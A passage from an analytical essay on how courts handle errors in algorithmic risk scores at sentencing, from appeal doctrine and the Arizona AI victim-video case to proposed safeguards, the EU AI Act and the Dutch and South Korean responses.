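Other defendants have lost despite clear errors. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing* (2011) describes the appeal of a man named Rivas, whose judge thought he had five earlier felonies when he had four, and wrongly called him a drug dealer. The appeal court acknowledged these and two other inaccuracies but did not think they had affected the sentence. In Lavalle Rimmer's appeal that year, both sides accepted that the information was wrong, but the court still found that the judge had not relied on it. The Public Defender's note on that case, also titled *Sentencing* (2011), reports that the court suggested a defendant needs something close to an explicit reference to the error.

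### When the wrong information is inside a score

A faulty risk score is harder to challenge than a misread record. Suppose a Wisconsin defendant discovers that his COMPAS report lists twelve earlier arrests when he had only two. He can easily prove that the entry is wrong. But the judge may have mentioned only the score, so the defendant also has to show that the score is wrong, and he needs COMPAS's secret weights to do that.

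The defendant must then show that the judge relied on the score. If the judge called it one factor among several, that should be enough in principle, because the score was part of the basis for the sentence. In practice, that remark makes reliance hard to prove, because an appeal court can take it to mean that the judge gave the score hardly any weight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court read the record this way in *Loomis*.

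Even if a defendant proves that the judge relied on a wrong score, the state can argue that the error was harmless. *Loomis* requires judges to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This requirement is meant to protect defendants from too much reliance on a score, but those reasons are also the state's best evidence that the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway. A judge who follows *Loomis* carefully may therefore leave a record that makes a wrong score almost impossible to appeal.

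Such appeals would usually fail for a statistical reason as well. In the Kentucky and Wisconsin bail studies, a recommendation changed roughly 6 of every 100 decisions. Nobody has measured the effect of a wrong score at sentencing, but if it were the same, about 6 of every 100 people with scores that were too high would get a harsher sentence because of the error. In any one case, there would be about a 94% chance that the error made no difference. A court that upheld every sentence that was probably unaffected would therefore uphold all 100, including the 6 that the error made harsher. If the state instead had to exclude any realistic possibility of harm, many more of the 100 people would get new sentences, including most of those whose sentences the error had not changed.

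Removing the false entry from the file is not always enough either. In *State v. Montroy* (2005), the sentencing judge ordered some inaccurate information struck out, so the appeal court held that Montroy couldn't show that the judge had relied on it. Yet according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing* (2005), the recommendation in his pre-sentence report was based on that information. *Tiepelman* later withdrew the parts of *Montroy* that required prejudicial reliance. The same problem could easily arise with a risk score, because if a judge strikes out false arrests, the "high risk" label they helped to produce will remain until someone recalculates it.

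### The Arizona video case

In September 2026 an Arizona court threw out the sentence in *State v. Horcasitas*, though it could not measure how much unreliable material, in this case synthetic victim testimony, had affected the sentence. The case did not involve a risk score or a recommended sentence.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave Horcasitas. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales wrote the words herself and wanted to sway the judge. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and felt it was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, more than the prosecutors had requested.

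On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own. The video included a disclosure that it was made with AI, but the court did not think this fixed the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the state had argued that the script was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and the message was consistent with something he had written.

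The judges couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had. They concluded that it had made the hearing fundamentally unfair. Horcasitas won even though nobody had objected to the video at the time, which meant he had to show "fundamental error", a more demanding standard than usual.

It isn't clear which way the video swayed the judge. A message of forgiveness might be expected to help the defendant, but Lang imposed the maximum sentence after remarking that he had not heard Pelkey ask for it. Wales told Gault that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, so she thinks the famous soundbite misrepresents him. Lang is due to resentence Horcasitas, and Wales is prepared to read the same script in her own voice.

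Some of the court's reasoning could help a defendant with a faulty score. If a judge calls a score persuasive and it later turns out to be wrong, the defendant can argue that it clearly affected the sentence, even though nobody can say by how much. The ruling also gives a reason not to rely too much on general warnings like the five that Wisconsin requires, because telling a judge that some material has limits does not make false material reliable.

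But researchers can check a risk score against later arrests, while nobody can check what Pelkey would have said, so the ruling offers little support to someone who objects to risk scores in general. It is more relevant when a number is not what it appears to be, such as an OxRec percentage that the software calculated with the wrong formula. Horcasitas also objected to the emotional weight of a lifelike video, and a bar chart has much less. The decision comes from a state appeal court, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

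The case may also have the unwelcome effect of encouraging judges to say less about what influences them, including risk scores. Horcasitas had a strong appeal largely because Lang had been so open about his reaction to the video. If Lang had been just as moved but had kept quiet, it would have been much harder to prove that the video mattered.

### Getting to see the assessment

A defendant can't use any of these arguments unless someone finds the error. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas judge used an LSI-R assessment to set the conditions of Walls's probation but let him see only a summary. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that this violated due process because Walls could not challenge the accuracy of the answers behind the result.

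The decision is unpublished, so it has limited force as precedent, and it concerned probation conditions, not a prison term. It still gave defendants more information than the Indiana Supreme Court did in *Malenchik*, where defence lawyers got only the results before the hearing.

When a tool's formula is secret, the lawyer needs the formula as well as the answers. Nguyen and colleagues report that private companies supply most of the tools that American state governments use. A company may refuse to reveal its formula's weights because they are a trade secret, and it has a real interest in protecting them, since a competitor could copy a published formula. The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in 2018 that courts should not let companies withhold evidence from criminal defendants on these grounds. The trade secret privilege developed in civil cases, and she called its extension to criminal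 cases "both harmful and unnecessary". A judge can instead order the company to disclose the formula under a protective order, which forbids the defence from sharing it.

Villasenor and Foggo also favour protective orders. They want a snapshot of the algorithm and its inputs saved each time a tool produces a score, so that an expert could examine both later. Without a snapshot, a software update could make an old score impossible to reproduce. Snapshots would be even more important for a tool that keeps learning from new cases, because its formula might change between the sentence and the appeal. They knew of no such tool in widespread use for criminal risk assessment in 2020.

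Protective orders would help a defendant whose lawyer can afford an expert, but they could also keep a fault hidden from everyone else. Suppose an expert discovers that a company's software has swapped two formulas, as the Dutch software did. The error might affect thousands of people, but the expert may be able to tell only the court and one defence team. Everyone else would have to find the same fault in their own cases. A court could reduce this problem by wording the order so that the expert can report faults to the agency that uses the tool.

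### An agency's duty to keep its information accurate

Canada's Supreme Court dealt with a similar fault in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about prison rather than sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess him. One was Static-99, an earlier form of a tool that Dutch probation services use. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools worked properly for Indigenous prisoners.

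Canadian law requires the Correctional Service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about prisoners accurate, up to date and complete. In Ewert v. Canada, a majority of the Supreme Court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools as well as facts such as dates and convictions. The service had known for years about concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but it had not done the research to find out. This breached its duty, even though Ewert had not proved that his own results were wrong.

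This approach places the duty on the organisation that can do the testing. It also avoids the question of reliance, because the agency's duty does not depend on what anyone later decides from the score.

However, the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and only declared that the service had broken the law. It did not cancel any decision about him. A duty like Canada's could have let Dutch defendants challenge the lack of new tests of OxRec without proving that the tool had lengthened their sentences, but a declaration alone would not have shortened those sentences.

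### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Even a perfectly accurate tool might leave a gap in responsibility. A philosophical argument for public control of sentencing starts with two imaginary judges: Judge Judy, who weighs every case herself, and Judge Joe, who always imposes the sentence a computer program recommends. The program is as good as Judy at choosing the right sentence, so inaccuracy can't explain any problem with Joe's approach.

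The proposed answer is that Joe's sentences fail to condemn anyone. A sentence can express how seriously the community takes a crime, which matters to victims as well as offenders. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought condemnation was part of what punishment is, and that a state that leaves a terrible crime unpunished may appear to condone it. Someone can accept the argument about Joe if they think a sentencing hearing can express condemnation and that this is worth preserving, even if they don't think condemnation justifies punishment.

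Joe could reject any recommendation, but he has stopped thinking about the reasons for each sentence. If the program recommended three years for a burglar, he could explain why he trusts the program but not why this burglar deserves three years. If the program had a hidden racial bias, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's own values. He is responsible for handing over the decision, but in an important sense he is not the author of the sentence.

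One solution is to require judges to understand each recommendation and weigh it for themselves, but this may be too much to expect if people tend to defer to machines. In debates about autonomous weapons, some people argue that humans can also exercise control earlier, when they design a system and set its limits. Similarly, the designers of a sentencing tool could be responsible for the sentences it predictably recommends. But a private company's programmers have no authority to condemn an offender in the community's name. This objection leads to a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires that people who act for the political community control sentencing decisions, whether or not they are judges.

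To meet this principle, the tool's designers must work within limits that reflect the community's values. A company's staff could do so if the government gave them a strict enough specification. The designers must also understand the tool well enough to be responsible for what it recommends, which is a problem if it uses machine learning that nobody can explain. Finally, the public must be able to see the sentence and broadly understand the reasons for it.

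COMPAS seems to fail on meaningful control because a private company chose the weights and keeps them secret. Virginia's worksheet does better because a public commission set the cutoff to carry out a policy on prison space. OxRec fails less obviously. A public agency used it and its formula was public, but for about seven years the software did not follow that formula. Nobody had chosen the percentages that Dutch judges read, so nobody had meaningful control over them.

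The argument applies less clearly to risk scores in general. If a judge gives a 19-year-old an extra year because people his age are often rearrested, the longer sentence suggests that his crime was worse than an older man's. That is misleading even if a public agency designed the score and the judge fully understood it.

Critics could also reply that a judge can condemn the crime in her own words and let a program choose the number of years. This would preserve only part of the message, because the length of the sentence is also part of it. A stern speech followed by a very short sentence would probably not convince the victim that the court took the crime seriously.

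The best objection to public control is that it might make sentencing less accurate. Joe's program is only as good as Judy, so the example doesn't show what to do when the less accountable option is more accurate. Suppose a secret commercial tool would give an undeserved year in prison to 5 of every 100 defendants, and a public one would give it to 10. The five additional people could reasonably object that a year of their lives matters more than whose judgement the sentence expresses. A defender of public control can point to evidence that simple, open formulas often predict about as well as secret ones, so that nobody has to choose between accuracy and public control. Where an open tool is less accurate, the defender still has to say how much more undeserved imprisonment they would accept to keep sentencing under public control.

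## Rules meant to make the judge's check work

A public agency can choose a tool openly, publish its formula and still send judges wrong scores, as the Dutch probation services did with OxRec. Seven safeguards could make wrong scores easier to catch or correct, but each addresses only some faults.

| Safeguard | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| The defence gets the completed input form | Wrong entries and missing facts |
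| The judge confirms the inputs on the record | Wrong entries that someone disputes |
| The report shows uncertainty beside the score | Too much confidence in a score based on thin, missing or disputed data |
| The judge gives written reasons for following as well as departing | Over-reliance and needless overrides |
| The agency revalidates the tool locally | Outdated or foreign weights, and large software faults |
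| The agency tests the installed software | Swapped formulas and mistyped weights |
| The agency recalculates old cases | People already affected by a fault that has come to light |

### Checking the answers with the defendant

Before the hearing, the probation office would send the defence every question and answer, with the source of each answer. The lawyer would go through them with the client. At the hearing, the judge would ask whether anyone disputes an entry and put the reply on the record. In Jason McDonald's case, someone would have had to deal with the grandmother's address, which was questioned in the report's narrative but accepted in its grid.

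The judge wouldn't have to settle every dispute. If the formula is public, the officer can calculate the score under each version of the disputed fact. When both scores fall in the same band, that fact probably doesn't matter much to the score. When they differ, as for the Dutch prisoner whose score rose from 40% to 57% because of one answer about drugs, the judge has to decide which answer is true or set the score aside.

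The evidence that this would reduce errors is indirect. The Harris County bail files show that the paperwork often contains the information needed to correct the database, but somebody still has to compare the two. The corrections could also be one-sided, since defendants gain nothing by reporting mistakes that help them. If 10 of 100 scores are ten points too high and another 10 are ten points too low, and the defence corrects only the high ones, the average score ends up one point too low. Giving the prosecutor the same form would reduce this problem.

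The main drawback is time. Ten extra minutes in each of the 44,000 or so cases a year in which the Dutch used OxRec would add up to about 7,300 hours, and each hearing takes up several people's time. It would take less staff time for the officer to read the answers back at the end of the interview and leave only the disputes for the judge.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

A margin of error printed next to a percentage can show that it is less exact than it looks, but the usual margin covers only chance variation in the data. If 510 of 1,000 similar people reoffended, the margin around 51% is about three points either way. The swapped OxRec formulas gave a score of 51% to people outside prison whose correct score was 40%. Printing a range of 48% to 54% would have made that score look more trustworthy, even though the range excluded the correct score.

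A more useful note to the judge would identify missing or disputed answers, show how far they could change the score, and show how the tool's predictions compared with later convictions in its last local test. For OxRec, the note could have included a warning that the form had no place to record psychosis and that the violence score might therefore be too low.

Another option, which McLaughlin and Spiess propose, is to give no recommendation when the tool's prediction is uncertain. The judge would then not have to fear contradicting the tool, and she could infer that the risk is probably somewhere in the middle.

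Real judges may interpret a missing recommendation differently, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when the recommendation box was empty. A recommendation may be missing because the risk is close to the cutoff or because the defendant's records are unavailable. A judge who mistakes the second reason for the first would assume a medium risk that nobody has estimated, so the form should state why the recommendation is missing.

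### Reasons for following as well as departing

Courts that want to control overrides often first consider asking judges to explain them. This gives judges a reason to follow the recommendation instead, because explaining an override takes effort and invites criticism.

The size of this effect depends on how much a judge minds writing reasons. For example, a sentencing judge might rate the harm of a needless prison term as 1 and the harm of a new crime by someone she has diverted as 4. She would then divert anyone whose risk of reoffending is 20% or less if she did not have to give reasons.

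Now suppose that explaining a departure costs her 0.25, whatever happens afterwards. (In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, by contrast, the extra cost arises only if the departure turns out badly.) If *p* is the risk, she will divert someone against a recommendation of prison only if

4*p* + 0.25 ≤ 1 − *p*

which means a risk of 15% or less. By the same reasoning, she will imprison someone against a recommendation of diversion only if his risk is above 25%. For everyone between 15% and 25%, she does whatever the tool recommends.

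If judges must explain their decisions only when they depart from a recommendation, the extra effort can lead them to follow one based on a wrong input. Suppose a false entry has changed a man's recommendation from diversion to prison. After hearing him, the judge puts his risk at 18%, below the 20% at which she would normally choose prison. She sends him to prison anyway, because she would have to explain diverting him. If she had to explain either decision, the effort would be the same for both and her threshold would return to 20%.

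Requiring judges to give reasons only when they override a recommendation discourages good overrides along with bad ones. It also produces a misleading record, because the court never learns why judges accepted recommendations that turned out to be wrong. People who want judges to follow recommendations more closely may still see the rule as an advantage, since many overrides seem to add errors.

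It is hard to tell from existing studies how much requiring a reason for overrides affects judges in practice. Kentucky began requiring a reason, however short, at the same time as it introduced the recommendations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Virginia's judges didn't have to give a reason and often overrode the tool, but the two states differ in so many other ways that comparing them proves little.

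Requiring reasons in every case takes more time and may produce stock phrases. A short form could limit both problems. The judge would state whether she accepts the risk estimate, if not, which fact she disputes, and which aim of punishment decided the sentence. Her answers would also let researchers separate disagreements about risk from deliberate mercy, which the Virginia data don't allow.

### Tests outside the courtroom

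Faults that affect everyone have to be found and corrected before the hearing. Local revalidation has the best evidence of these safeguards, because it led OxRec's developers to correct the Swedish formula before Dutch judges saw any scores.

An agency should run such a test on the scores that judges received, as well as on the published formula. The swap gave a score of 35% to people outside prison whose correct score was 28%. If the formula was otherwise sound, about 280 of every 1,000 such people would have reoffended within two years, instead of the predicted 350. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30. OxRec came into use in 2018, so a routine check could have exposed the fault by around 2021.

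Testing the software on invented defendants is quicker than tracking real ones, because nobody has to wait for people to reoffend. The agency can rerun the same test cases after every update, and the cost hardly depends on how many people the tool will score. A court that uses a secret formula can't calculate the scores itself, but it could require the company to supply test cases and have an independent expert check them.

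Neither test would reveal a false conviction in an individual defendant's file, and revalidation against arrests or convictions does not correct for uneven policing.

### Going back to old cases

Once an agency finds a fault, it can rerun the saved answers through the corrected formula and list the people whose risk band changes. The most urgent cases are people who were scored too high and are still serving their sentences. The agency would tell them and their lawyers, and a judge could then decide whether to reconsider the sentence. Such a review shouldn't lengthen anyone's sentence, since the people whose scores were too low did nothing to cause the mistake.

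Researchers who recalculated Maryland's guideline worksheets found errors in about one in ten, so recalculation can find mistakes that nobody noticed in court. It can't show what sentence a judge would have given with the correct score, but it can identify the people affected.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these safeguards legally binding for "high-risk" systems, including tools that estimate whether a person will reoffend and tools that help a judge apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a risk tool for criminal courts as an example of a high-risk system. It also includes software that suggests wording for a decision based on the outcomes of similar cases, so Vincent Chiao's proposed sentencing tool would probably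 count too.

Three articles of the Act matter most here:

- Article 10 covers data quality. The data used to build and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting in which people will use it.
- Article 14 covers human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result.
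- Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. If they control the inputs, they must make sure that these are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

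Article 10 comes close to requiring local revalidation, and an agency would struggle to defend weights based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009 under it. Article 26 is less suited to mistakes about one person, because a robbery conviction entered against the wrong man is relevant input even though it is false. European data protection law deals with that case more directly by requiring agencies to keep personal data accurate.

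Article 86 comes closest in the Act to requiring two-sided reasons. It gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them. The deployer that made the decision must give the explanation. With OxRec, the probation services use the tool and the judge passes sentence, so it isn't obvious who would have to give it.

An agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that a human will decide. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, and its draft allows no exemption for a court's reoffending tool, because it profiles people. This partly answers Ben Green's complaint that oversight makes untested tools look acceptable. But human involvement can still help legitimise a tool elsewhere in the Act. The ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality doesn't cover tools that support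 a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

The draft exempts software that only checks a probation officer's form for blanks and mismatched dates, which seems sensible. It also exempts software that collects and sorts a person's earlier convictions for a human officer, though another person's record could easily end up in the file. The exemption doesn't cover a component that feeds results into a larger system and materially influences the decision.

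### When the rules start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for these tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

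Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This is why Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that the Act will apply to OxRec from 2030. The inspectorate reported before the 2026 amendments, which did not change that date.

The transition rules could lead an agency to leave an outdated tool alone for a few more years. If the probation services rebuild OxRec with Dutch data and relaunch it before December 2027, they probably have until 2030 to comply. If they do the same work in 2028, the full requirements could apply immediately.

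### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

These rules apply to OxRec only if it is an "AI system", and Dutch experts disagree about whether it is. Under the Act's definition, that depends on whether OxRec "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The inspectorate argues that it does. OxRec's developers used a statistical method to estimate how the risk factors relate to reoffending from the records of the Swedish prisoners, which were labelled by whether and when each had reoffended. The inspectorate calls this supervised machine learning, although most researchers would call it ordinary statistics.

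*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) weighs the arguments for and against counting OxRec as an AI system under the AI Act. OxRec doesn't learn while in use, but the definition doesn't require this, since it includes only that a system *may* adapt. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec is simple, but no such rule of thumb would reproduce its results.

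A better argument for not calling the method machine learning is that people fixed its structure in advance. They decided that age and past convictions would each count separately, and the method only estimated the weights. A neural network could detect on its own that young people with many convictions form a special group. But Bijlsma and colleagues point out that some spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call those filters machine learning. The label seems to depend partly on who is using the method and whether they want to explain past results or predict new ones.

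They are also unconvinced by the inspectorate's view that STATIC-99R and its two companion tools are not AI. The inspectorate reasons that humans devised the scoring rules, but the tools are also based on statistical research, and the exception for rules written by humans appears to be meant for tasks such as sorting a customer database. A tool that officers can fill in on paper is harder to classify as AI, however, because an AI system has to be "machine-based".

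A broad reading could turn the Act into a law about statistics, with consequences for schools, banks and hospitals that its drafters may not have intended. But a narrow reading would remove protection in a field the Act explicitly classifies as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the EU's Court of Justice, whose reading would bind everyone, unlike the Commission's guidelines.

The distinction makes little sense for a defendant, because a score that is wrong due to swapped formulas does the same harm whether the formula came from a neural network, a regression or a committee. A national legislature could avoid the dispute by requiring tests of any score that goes to a sentencing judge, however the agency produced it.

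### The Dutch follow-up

The inspectorate didn't wait for the Court of Justice. It told the probation services to do five things:

1. Set up proper management of how they develop, use and maintain algorithms.
2. Validate the risk tools regularly, in a way that matches how officers use them, and retrain AI systems such as OxRec.
3. Check that the software is correct, including after every change.
4. Comply with the existing rules on data protection, discrimination and meaningful human involvement, as well as the AI Act.
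5. Report on progress every six months.

Some of these duties already apply whether or not a tool counts as AI. European data protection law requires a formal assessment of the privacy risks of profiling tools, but the probation services had no such assessment for any of their four risk tools.

The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid responded in February 2026 that the services would follow all five recommendations. Besides the work on the software, the services had commissioned a privacy assessment for OxRec. They also planned a protocol for evaluating each tool and a study of whether the neighbourhood and income questions are discriminatory. STATIC-99R and its companion tools stayed in use. The services have asked the ministry to fund the improvements.

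Under the five recommendations, the services would not have to recalculate old scores or inform the people affected. The programme will therefore probably protect future defendants much better than people sentenced between 2018 and 2026.

### South Korea's plans

South Korea's courts can make these choices before judges start relying on a tool. In December 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a staged Judicial AI Roadmap, which includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Sungsoo Choi and Oh (2026) describe the plan in *Governing adjudication with AI*, a review of Korean research on predicting court judgments.

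They found lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely apart. No study had authors from both professions, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model. They want the two groups to build principles such as judicial independence, the duty to give reasons, and punishment according to blame into the design from the start. They also want courts to begin with models people can interpret, and to show how much each fact contributed to a prediction.

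A breakdown of how much each fact adds to the score would help expose wrong inputs. If the screen shows that "four earlier convictions" accounts for most of a high score, a defendant with one conviction knows what to challenge. The breakdown would help much less with a wrong weight, because it would show each fact's contribution as calculated by the faulty formula.

Choi and Oh also propose treating guilt, the applicable law and the sentence as three separate predictions, which could make errors easier to trace. If a model recommends five years because it has classified a theft as a robbery, a judge who sees only "five years" may think the model is harsh. Seeing the classification would let the judge correct it.
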